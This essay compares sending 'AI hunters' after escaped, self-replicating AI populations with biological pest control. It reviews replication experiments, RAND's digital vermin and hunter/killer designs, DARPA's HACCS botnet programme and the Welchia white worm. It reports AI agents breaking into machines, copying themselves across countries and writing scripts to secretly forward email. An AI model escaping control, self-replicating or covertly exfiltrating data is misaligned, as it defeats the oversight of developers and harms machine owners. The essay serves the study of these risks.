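# AI hunters against escaped AI populations, and the risk that they become invaders

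## Escaped AI populations and how biological control works

An AI system normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and the developer can stop it by ending the program. The developer can no longer do this once working copies run on many machines in many countries, mostly machines whose owners do not know the copies are there. An *escaped AI population* consists of copies of an AI system that run and multiply on machines outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator.

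One proposed remedy for escaped AI is an *AI hunter*, another AI system built to find and remove the escaped copies, including on machines whose owners have not given it access. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, have sketched designs along these lines. A hunter able to follow an escaped AI anywhere might be just as hard to remove afterwards. Biologists have faced a similar dilemma for more than a century when releasing natural enemies of insect pests and weeds. Some releases ended an infestation cheaply, but in others the released animal became an invader itself. There is no public record of anyone sending an AI hunter after an escaped AI, so the evidence on whether doing so would be wise comes from biology, earlier computer worms, mathematical models and experiments with AI agents.

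### Why there is no switch

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. To act on a computer, it also needs software to run the file, a program called a harness that lets it issue commands, and a prompt containing its starting instructions. Once a powerful enough machine has all of these, the copy can run without relying on any other machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a spreading population of such copies has "no single off switch", since stopping it means disabling every copy. A cloud company can close the accounts it finds, and a court can order the seizure of servers in its own country, but copies elsewhere keep running. If a clean-up clears 99 of every 100 machines and the remaining copies can still spread, the population returns to its old size within seven doublings.

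An escaped population could pay for its machines or steal them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which draws on a March 2026 paper from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, describes a system that pays. It earns revenue, keeps it in a digital wallet whose keys it holds, buys its own computing power and replicates in order to persist. Theft is older and simpler. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have always run on other people's hardware.

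The definition also does not depend on who started the spread. A criminal might deliberately launch the first copy, or a model might copy itself out of a data centre without being asked. Air and colleagues treat these as separate threats, which they are for prevention, but whoever has to clear the machines afterwards faces much the same task either way.

### What has happened so far

In public discussion in 2026, "rogue AI" referred to several different kinds of event. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. A break-in is unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery, and human criminals do it every day. A break-out occurs when an AI system leaves the closed environment its developer meant to keep it in. OpenAI's test agents did both when they attacked the AI company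 Hugging Face in July 2026. In the other test incidents known by early August, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the models already had internet access, by mistake or by design, so they broke in without needing to break out.

Sourbut classes full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps near. An escaped population would be a case of full escape. The July agents fell short of that, mainly, it seems, because OpenAI could still shut the runs down once it noticed the activity. ITWeb stresses that the agents earned nothing and bought no computing power, but this seems less important because a population can run on stolen machines without earning anything.

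Reports from the rest of the autumn gave no reason to reclassify full escape. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Outages hit Microsoft, an American airline, a bank and the US aviation regulator the same month, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

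Predictions about escaped AI go far beyond what has been recorded so far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common direction. Paul Christiano, who had led safety at the US government's main AI agency until that year, argued in a series of November lectures that an out-of-control swarm might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. According to the summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also explained why shutting down such a swarm would be harder than people assume. Others object to the whole framing. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the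 computer scientist Vishal Misra, who says the summer's agents did what their training had prepared them to do inside very lax test environments. Misra may well be right about the agents' motives, but his point leaves open whether copies of an AI are capable of spreading and surviving, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Experiments with AI that copies itself

The first systematic tests of self-replication came in 2025, when Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench. Its tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers scored the tasks separately and did not run them as one sequence. The five leading models they tested completed many of the tasks, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

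Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the whole sequence in May 2026. In the basic set-up, an agent started on one machine with a single prompt that identified a second machine as the target. The agent had to break into the target, take control and install a full working copy of a language model there without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

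Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance. The older model gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights across in only 8. The newer model gained control in 35 runs and moved the weights in all 35. Both models could therefore hack these targets reliably, but the newer one was better at transferring a huge file and getting unfamiliar software to run.

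The 81% leaves out four runs in which Opus 4.6 refused the task, and with those included the rate is 72%. Refusals matter far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rate drops from 33% to 15% when they are included. A more serious qualification is that the agents in these runs installed a copy of Qwen, a family of open-weight models that anyone may download, because the weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers. The figure therefore measures skill at setting up some model on a captured machine. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

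The Qwen models did copy themselves, but less reliably. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs that it did not refuse. Air and colleagues also gave that model one prompt on a machine in Canada and let it continue. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the American copy then attacked one in Finland, and the Finnish copy attacked one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

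The targets were poorly defended. Each had one easy weakness that the researchers had planted, and none of the defensive layers, such as intrusion detection, that a company would usually have. The targets also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents knew which machine to attack, so Air and colleagues did not test whether they could find reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough graphics processors, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a replication takes with the median of ten days that a company takes to detect an intruder. The comparison is loose because human intruders often take care to stay hidden, whereas an agent that moves about 119 gigabytes of weights leaves traces, as Air and colleagues point out, although routine work with AI models leaves similar ones.

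In a second experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Earlier worms carried a fixed list of attacks, so patching the flaws on the list stopped them. This worm examined each machine it reached, worked out an attack for it, and revised the plan if the attack failed. It installed the model on captured machines that had a suitable processor. On weaker devices it installed only the rest of its software, which sent queries to a machine that had the model. A population built this way needs some powerful machines but can also occupy many weak ones.

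In each of 15 trials, Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took elevated control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (They also state that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%; the higher figure appears to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses.) Some lines of descent reached seven generations. The worm also read published warnings as it went, which let it exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

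The researchers had seeded the network with common weaknesses, which made it easier to attack, but they also gave the worm no means of hiding and built in features to contain it. They released their paper before it had passed peer review. The worm was malware that people designed and launched, so it is evidence of what a population could do once loose, but it doesn't indicate whether a model would release one unprompted. On that question, Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

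In a study of 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a model of 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, according to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026). Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly half an hour for a page of text. In a separate test, after the researchers had made access easy, a larger model, GLM-5.2, spread a smaller one to all eight devices of a virtual network in four out of five trials. No small model has yet completed the whole process reliably by itself, but Anthropic expects that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

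Outside experts disagreed about the study. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it interesting but detects "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is reasonable to consider but its likelihood is unknown. Ji's view seems better, because the experiments together make it hard to dismiss full escape as technically impossible, but each removed some obstacle that an AI would face on the open internet.

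### How biological control works

Ecologists are familiar with populations that feed on what they find, breed unaided and recover from piecemeal removal. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez compare AI that slips out of control to feral animals, such as the goats that people brought to islands, which then destroyed the vegetation. They warn that attempts to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. Biological control is one such attempt, and its long history includes both good and bad results.

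Biological control starts from the observation that an insect or plant in its native range lives among predators, parasites and diseases that evolved alongside it and hold its numbers down. When people carry the species to another continent, usually by accident, most of those enemies stay behind. If the climate and food suit it, the species multiplies far beyond its density at home. Cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, arrived in California in the 1860s, and by the 1880s it was ruining citrus groves faster than growers could treat or burn the infested trees.

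To control a pest, entomologists search its native range for species that feed on it and choose one to introduce, called the *control agent*. In 1888 the US Department of Agriculture sent Albert Koebele to Australia for this purpose, and he shipped home a small ladybird, the vedalia beetle. The choice depends largely on the agent's *host range*, the set of species it can attack and live on. A narrow host range gives the agent high *specificity*, meaning that it reliably attacks its target and little else. The broader the range, the greater the risk of *non-target harm*, which is damage to species nobody meant to attack.

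Researchers next quarantine the candidate in a sealed laboratory, rid it of any parasites, and offer it a series of species it might meet after release. They start with the pest's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, paying particular attention to crops and valued native species. If the candidate feeds or breeds on the wrong species, they normally drop it. Koebele's beetles were not tested as thoroughly. Modern testing developed later, partly because some early agents attacked other species.

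The researchers then release the agent, often at several sites because small founding groups die out easily. Many agents fail at this stage. An agent that survives and breeds may reach *establishment*, meaning that its population maintains itself without further releases. It then follows the pest into places that no spraying crew would visit. The vedalia beetle spread so well that the scale stopped being a serious problem for California's growers within about two years. The pest seldom disappears completely, because the agent runs short of food as the pest becomes scarce. Both usually persist at low numbers.

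Biological control is cheap because the agent establishes itself, but this also makes mistakes permanent, since nobody can recall an agent that breeds in the wild. A more cautious variant uses *self-limiting* agents, which die out unless somebody renews them. Greenhouse growers, for example, release predators that cannot survive the local winter. The growers have to buy new predators each season, and the predators do nothing about pests outside the greenhouse.

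### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Escaped AIs resemble pests more closely than AI hunters resemble biological control agents. Like the scale insect, an escaped AI population would grow without outside help and return from any remnant a clean-up missed. A hunter that copied itself would also share the main advantage of an established control agent, since it could get to machines no human team would reach.

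The comparison is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Escaped AI has no native range, and therefore no natural enemies to import, so engineers would have to design the hunter. They could do things entomologists can't, such as build in a limit on its lifespan, but the only evidence of its behavior would be test results. A biological control agent, by contrast, has fed in the wild for thousands of generations before it enters quarantine, and researchers can go and observe what it eats there.

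Escaped AI systems also adapt differently from insects. Insects become resistant over generations, as the few that happen to survive an attack breed. A copy of an AI system can decide to change its behaviour within its own lifetime, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built did whenever an attack failed. It may also pass on what it has learned. Banyan Hill describes a test in Anthropic's study in which successive copies of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, each with its predecessor's notes on what had and had not worked.

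The two cases also differ in what counts as success. A citrus grower can live with a few scale insects on each tree as long as the beetles are there too. It is much less clear whether anyone could tolerate a small, permanent remnant of escaped AI and the permanent hunters needed to keep it small.

| Point of comparison | Pest and control agent | Escaped AI and AI hunter | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
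| Growth of the target | The pest breeds unaided | Copies install further copies unaided | Yes |
| Incomplete removal | Survivors repopulate the area | Surviving copies repopulate the machines | Yes |
| Reach of the remedy | An established agent follows the pest | Only a hunter that spreads by itself could do this | In part |
| Origin of the enemy | Biologists find it in the pest's native range | No natural enemies exist; engineers design the hunter | No |
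| Evidence of specificity | Feeding record in the wild, plus quarantine tests | Tests alone | In part |
| Change in the target | Selection over generations | Decision by a single copy, which can hand on notes | No |
| Acceptable result | Low, stable numbers of the pest | Possibly nothing short of complete removal | Doubtful |

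## The case for releasing AI hunters

The case for AI hunters rests on two problems with cleaning up an escaped AI. A clean-up that misses a few copies may have to start again, and many of the machines it needs to reach belong to people who don't know that anything is wrong. The fullest treatment of this case is a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which compares three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world. One of them is to send out AI tools that spread as well.

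Vermeer judges that such tools "appear relatively more likely to be effective" than his other two options, but he calls them highly speculative and does not recommend releasing them. His main conclusion is that governments may have no effective remedy and should therefore make sure they never need one.

### An emergency with few options

The paper deals only with the worst case, in which an AI is, or soon will be, distributed across the globe and presents a likely and imminent threat of catastrophe to the public and to the continuity of the US government. Vermeer supposes that an AI this dangerous might be deeply integrated with important systems, able to act in the physical world as well as on networks, and able to survive without people to maintain it. This goes far beyond the self-copying that researchers have produced in laboratories. RAND has also run an exercise with a less extreme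 scenario, in which participants advise the US president after learning that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

Vermeer chose his three options because each could have global reach and because the United States might be able to carry it out alone and at short notice. He therefore excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, as well as efforts to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes physical strikes on power stations and computing sites, because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

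One remaining option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces sudden voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. However, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a near-full-strength field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The pulses might also do more harm to people than to the AI, by destroying the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting it.

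Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The most promising target he finds is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection is harder still because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied and organise that work without the internet.

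AI tools look better than Vermeer's other two options. They could act on infected machines while leaving most of the world's infrastructure working, and one of his two designs for them would remove the escaped copies instead of just isolating them. But being better than 150 nuclear detonations doesn't make them a good idea, and the options that Vermeer left out may be better than any of the three. He partly acknowledges this. Governments that had planned together before a crisis could respond with rapid local and national action, which he excludes only because he assumes that nobody has prepared.

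### Digital vermin

The first of the two designs adapts an idea from Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND, who imagined digital organisms that escape from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer's *digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the AI. He compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until a machine can do nothing else. He also compares them to programs that criminals hide on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that the vermin's calculations would be useless.

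According to Vermeer, the vermin need enough offensive skill to break into machines and stay there. They also need to modify themselves, so that they can colonise unfamiliar systems and survive the AI's efforts to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he considers this optional, partly because the AI might discover and exploit it.

He assumes that the offensive skill would be available, since the escaped AI would presumably have it already. This is reasonable if the AI's developer still has the original model and can use it for defence, but less so if the escaped AI came from a hostile state or has improved since it escaped. Vermeer is more doubtful about self-modification, because a sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out. It might also have secured its machines against them in advance.

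Digital vermin would not need to recognise the AI, an advantage the paper doesn't mention. A hunter has to work out which files and processes on a machine belong to its target, whereas a program that takes up all the processing power slows down everything.

The main objection to digital vermin is that by filling a server's processor, they would slow legitimate software, such as a hospital's, along with any escaped AI. In biological control this is called non-target harm, and here it would be part of the method. Vermeer openly describes releasing digital vermin as the equivalent of introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. At best, the vermin seem likely only to delay the AI, because they would leave its files in place and any surviving copies could start up again once the vermin stopped. To prevent that, somebody would have to either keep the vermin running indefinitely or follow them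 with a tool that removes the AI.

### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's other design is closer to a biological control agent. *Hunter/killer AI* would spread to the machines the escaped AI had infected, then find and eradicate it. If this worked as intended, the owners would regain control of their machines.

This design also has three minimum requirements. The hunter must have the same offensive skill that digital vermin need. It must be strong enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing resources of its own. It must also stay under human control or be effectively aligned with people, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intend.

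Vermeer suspects that nobody could meet the last two requirements together. An escaped AI acts without asking anyone, and a hunter without the same independence might lose to it. If a human had to approve every machine the hunter entered, the hunter would stay under control but could move no faster than the people reading its requests. A rule against changing its own code would make the hunter more predictable, but the escaped AI could then learn to defeat its tactics. If the hunter had orders to stay out of hospitals and power stations, an escaped AI that learned of the orders could hide there.

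The paper considers pairing the hunter with guardrail AI, other AI systems that would watch it and keep it within limits. Vermeer worries that these limits might make the hunter too weak to compete.

He calls both designs "tool AI", which he defines as narrow models whose agency, or capacity for independent action, developers have removed or restricted. The name may not fit a hunter, because it is hard to see how such a model could pursue an adaptive opponent across unfamiliar machines. Either the hunter would have a lot of agency, and so not be a tool in this sense, or something else would have to make up for the lack of it.

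### The advantage in computing power

Vermeer suggests that computing power could make up for a hunter's restrictions. An escaped AI would probably have to steal the machines it ran on, overcoming the defences of each one, and would end up with a scattered collection of devices. A government-authorised hunter could use whole data centres. If more computing power makes an AI system more capable, a restricted hunter might beat an unrestricted target just by having far more of it. Strength and control would still conflict, but the defenders could accept a somewhat weaker hunter in exchange for more control.

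The experiments so far give this argument some support. The model on Anthropic's television boxes ran very slowly, and the Palisade researchers expected suitable servers to be hard to find. A hunter run from a data centre would have neither problem. It could also examine many infected machines at once and test an attack on a replica before using it.

A hunter of this kind might also be easier to control. It could copy the design of Guan and colleagues' worm, with the model in a government data centre and only simple programs on the infected machines. If the operators turned off the model, those programs would have nothing to direct them. Vermeer does not propose this arrangement, but under it the data centre that gives the hunter its strength would also give the operators some control.

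But Vermeer says that this argument holds only if capability depends on available computing power, and there are reasons to think that it would do so only in part. More computing power helps a hunter plan an attack, but the hunter still needs a way into the infected machine. If the escaped AI has repaired the flaw it used to get in, the hunter faces a better-defended machine than the AI did. The AI may also have added other defences.

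Vermeer reserves these measures for an AI that may be highly integrated with key systems, and his requirements for hunter/killer AI assume an opponent with significant computing resources. Such an AI would not have to rely on weak machines like television boxes. Hunters' computing advantage is probably largest early in an escape, when the population is small and its machines are poor, but few governments would accept the risks of releasing a hunter at that stage.

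The advantage also depends on the network. In Vermeer's layered strategy, the tools would attack first, and an internet shutdown could then limit any further spread. A hunter that relied on a distant data centre would lose its connection when the shutdown began. The strategy works better if the hunter has finished by then or can keep running without the data centre, but that independence also makes it harder to stop.

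### DARPA's plan for hunting botnets

A US government agency tried to build something similar before escaped language models were a concern. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, invited proposals for software agents that would enter other people's networks and disable botnets. The programme's founding document, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), argues that better security on military networks does little to stop a botnet, because most of the hijacked machines belong to neutral third parties. Cleaning up machines one by one takes too much time and money. DARPA concluded that an effective remedy had to work even when the owners didn't know about the infection and took no part in removing it.

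The best practical argument for AI hunters is that permission from machine owners is slow to obtain, and some owners will never answer. This argument does not depend on a catastrophe. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a briefing for potential bidders, adds that most botnet machines are outside US jurisdiction. Angelos Keromytis, who managed the programme, also called earlier attempts to fight botnets on other people's machines feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe. One of his examples was the worm Welchia.

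HACCS divided the work into stages. Researchers would first look for the traffic that carries orders to botnets, and identify the devices and software on each infected network. They would then prepare ways in through publicly known flaws. Keromytis ruled out undisclosed flaws. His slides cite a 2015 Verizon finding that 99.9% of exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, which gave him reason to think that public ones would be enough. Once inside, an agent would find its own way to the infected devices and disable the botnet's software, which DARPA calls an implant. If it could not get into a device, it might block the implant's communications from elsewhere on the network.

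The agents could choose their own route through an unfamiliar network, subject to *rules of operation* on where they could go and when they had to stop. The rules could put some kinds of network out of bounds. An agent had to shut down cleanly once it had finished its task or determined that the network contained no botnet. Keromytis told bidders that an agent might stay behind to prevent reinfection, but only for a limited time. The plan was to identify infected networks and insert agents that would then move around inside them. DARPA did not ask for agents that would spread by themselves across the internet, as Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would.

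DARPA set targets for each of the programme's three phases, which were to last 16 months each.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses characterised | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of botnet detection and network identification | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Working ways in through known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated networks for testing the agents | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
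| Share of the agents' code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

Even the final accuracy target would have allowed many unnecessary break-ins. Suppose one network in 100 is infected, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of infected networks and 95% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 networks, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 infected ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. About five out of six agents would then enter a clean network. DARPA required agents to shut down if they found no botnet, which suggests it expected some such errors.

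The targets for verification were stricter. The final phase called for mathematical proofs that the rules of operation and 95% of the agents' code did what their specifications required. Such proofs, known as formal verification, give much stronger assurance than testing code on examples. DARPA set no numerical limit on damage to the networks, but Keromytis told bidders to minimise side effects and to understand and measure any they could not avoid. He did not exclude critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, where the rules of operation would determine whether and how an agent acted.

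HACCS is therefore a partial answer to Vermeer's worry about strength and control. Its designers wanted agents that could improvise a route but provably could not break certain rules. This was a reasonable goal for conventional software, but it would be much harder to achieve for a hunter built around a large language model, because nobody can yet prove how such a model will behave in every situation. Engineers could still verify the conventional software around the model, including a filter that blocked forbidden actions. The filter would help most with simple rules, such as a fixed list of networks to avoid, and least when the hunter had to judge whether an action would do harm.

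Botnets are also easier to fight than an escaped AI would be. An ordinary botnet implant waits for orders, so its traffic can give it away, and blocking that traffic makes it largely harmless. A copy of an AI system that has its own weights can keep working without orders. Blocking communications would be more effective against a population like the one in the worm experiment, where many devices depended on a model running elsewhere. DARPA did plan to use red teams, which play the part of the enemy, but none of its numerical targets measured success against an opponent that adapted to the agents.

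### What the programme delivered

HACCS received serious funding. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.2 million for the programme in the 2018 financial year, $19.0 million in 2019 and a request for $22.5 million in 2020. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*, three of the contracts went to Kudu Dynamics ($7.9 million), Sotera Defense Solutions ($7.3 million) and Aarno Labs ($6.5 million). The budget document also shows that DARPA planned to proceed cautiously, testing the agents in synthetic environments in 2019 and in contained ones in 2020.

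It is much less clear what the money achieved. *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations* (Munoz) reports that Peter Highnam, then DARPA's acting director, told reporters the programme was making strides in bringing AI into cyber operations. He gave no figures to support this. DARPA now lists HACCS as complete, but its page on the programme describes the aims without reporting whether the agents met their targets. The targets are therefore good evidence of what DARPA thought it would need before releasing software onto strangers' machines, but they don't show that anyone can build such software.

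DARPA allowed four years for the research and encouraged bidders to offer up to two more for integration. It then intended to pass the technology to partners with the legal authority to operate it, rather than use the agents itself. Keromytis told bidders that questions of doctrine and law were outside the programme's technical scope. Vermeer assumes a crisis in which the United States has to act at short notice. If HACCS is any guide to how long the work takes, a hunter would be available only if somebody had started building it years earlier, probably without knowing what kind of AI it would have to fight.

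## The case against any defender that spreads by itself

The worm Welchia, one of the earlier attempts that Keromytis criticised, spread across the internet in August 2003, removing another worm and repairing the flaw that worm had exploited. Security researchers call a worm a *white worm* if its releaser claims a benign purpose. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would also be a white worm, because it would spread by breaking into machines. Researchers have argued against white worms for decades, and their objections also apply to AI hunters unless escaped AI differs in some way that changes the argument.

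### The objections

In the early 1990s Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked the members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial computer virus. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (Bontchev 1994) sorts their answers into twelve objections and checks several real programs against them. Some were viruses that hunted other viruses. Their programmers hoped they would spread quickly and update themselves, but users found them as unwelcome as the viruses they removed. By Bontchev's count, ten of the twelve objections applied to these virus hunters. A few of those objections concern the software of the time, but most of the rest reappear in later writing on worms.

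Schneier (2003), a security technologist, treats consent as the main issue in an essay on benevolent worms. He argues that good software distribution lets people choose options, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a record of what is installed where. A worm spreads best without any of these features, since asking owners questions slows it down. Asking permission can also do harm. Bontchev imagines a virus on a hospital computer that pauses an urgent program to request permission while a patient's life depends on the result.

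Another objection is that nobody can put a limit on the damage from a mistake. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, compare a worm with a vulnerability scanner, a tool that checks a list of machines for known flaws. If the list contains a wrong address, the scanner probes one wrong machine, but a worm given the same address infects that machine and may spread from it to many others. They also consider a worm that is allowed to attack a certain range of private addresses only from inside that range. Different organisations use the same private addresses internally, so an infected laptop could carry the worm from one company to another without breaking the rule.

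Mistakes are also hard to reverse. An author who finds a bug in a released virus has to replace every copy, which Bontchev calls an almost untreatable problem. Schneier points out that administrators have broken software on hundreds of machines at once even with ordinary tools, which they could switch off, unlike a program that spreads by itself.

Testing could reduce mistakes, but a worm is unusually hard to test. Bontchev accepts that a virus can be tried on a reasonably large number of systems, but it may still reach others its author has never heard of, including some that did not exist when it was released. Weaver and Ellis add that defenders would have very little time for testing if they wrote the worm during an attack. Preparing it in advance creates a different risk, because something has to trigger the launch, and the best worm detectors they knew of gave a false alarm slightly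 more than once a day.

The legal objection is that entering somebody else's machine without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention. Weaver and Ellis extend this objection even to a government-authorised worm. If the worm enters a computer in another country, that country's law applies, and if it seriously damages government systems there, that government might treat the intrusion as an act of war.

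Weaver and Ellis also argue that white worms are unnecessary. An organisation can equip its computers with a patch-management program that accepts repairs and other instructions from an administrator. The program updates exactly the machines it is installed on, and it can work faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for targets. Any machine that an owner could prepare for a white worm could run this program instead. Defenders who have legitimate access therefore don't need a worm, and releasing one without that access is a crime.

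Bontchev is less strict. He would accept a self-copying program that entered a computer only with the owner's signed invitation and obeyed a signed order to stop. His best example is company anti-virus software that copies its newest version to each computer that logs in to the network. Schneier calls viral propagation "inherently bad", but Bontchev's position seems better, because copying does little harm when the owner has agreed to it and can stop it. The practical difference is small, though, because Weaver and Ellis would probably classify his example as patch management, and none of these writers would accept a program that breaks in.

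### Welchia

Blaster, the worm that Welchia hunted, appeared in the week of 11 August 2003 and used a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch in mid-July. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, dates the first report of Welchia, also known as Nachi, to 18 August. ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) reports that on an infected computer Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the machine. In Help Net Security's *New Worm Installs Security Patches*, F-Secure's Mikko Hypponen says he had seen similar programs before, but none that applied Microsoft's own patches.

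Welchia's repair was incomplete. According to a technical notice quoted in *AT&T Blocking ICMP* (Segal, 2003), the worm also spread through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, and left that one open. The worm's author never signed it, but hid a text in it that greeted a wife and baby and said the worm would remove itself in 2004.

Most of the harm came from the way Welchia searched for new machines. Before attacking, it sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a computer is at an address. A single ping adds almost no traffic, but every infected machine was sending them at a high rate. Weaver and Ellis blame a faulty scanner, and note that Blaster searched more slowly and disrupted networks much less. On 21 August, Pearson (2003), in *Welchia/Nachi and ICMP on Abilene*, reported that traffic of this type entering Abilene, a fast network linking American universities,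 was reaching 500,000 packets a second. Rowe (2003), in *Urgent*, wrote that the flood had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University, though that month's power cut contributed. According to Symantec, Welchia was also preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

The best-known victim was the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which served the US Navy's shore bases. Accounts of the damage vary widely. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 PCs, when the network had 96,815 users. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a press report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* has the mildest account, quoting a spokesman for EDS, which ran the network, who described "intermittent problems" in reaching outside networks. Officials said the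 network never fully crashed and programs on people's own computers kept working. About 5,000 computers were still affected on the morning of 21 August, and technicians had to visit some remote sites. By the next day the network was about 95% operational.

These accounts conflict less than they seem, because a PC with no working web connection can still run a word processor. EDS also had a reason to play down the outage, and Weaver's figure was second-hand. A large part of the network, perhaps half, probably lost useful email and web access for some of that week, without lasting damage.

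The Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its anti-virus software to recognise it, but the software could not recognise Welchia until its supplier issued an update on the Monday night. By then thousands of machines had the new worm. The Navy had also spent weeks testing the patch that Welchia installed, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to roll it out. According to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms*, the Department of Veterans Affairs also handled Blaster well, but then found that its network could not carry the load from Welchia.

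Welchia was still causing trouble in September, when it reached the State Department. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that it disrupted the system embassies used to check visa applicants against police and terrorism records. The department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it disinfected the network. The system was down for a few hours but was not damaged, and the Associated Press described the outage as "not a major problem".

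Weaver and Ellis also say that Welchia opened a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control the machine, and that it installed the patch mainly to keep competitors out. If so, it was an attack presented as a repair. The evidence for the backdoor is mixed. Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense made the same claim in Route Fifty's *New worm reportedly fixes RPC vulnerability* (2003), but he had not yet finished a detailed analysis. A notice in the University of North Texas web archive also describes a worm built to keep control of the machines it captured. However, Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) describes the supposed backdoor as the connection the worm used to copy itself to the next machine. Mueller (2003), in *W32/Welchia, W32/Nachi backdoor?*, gives the same explanation and declines to call it a backdoor.

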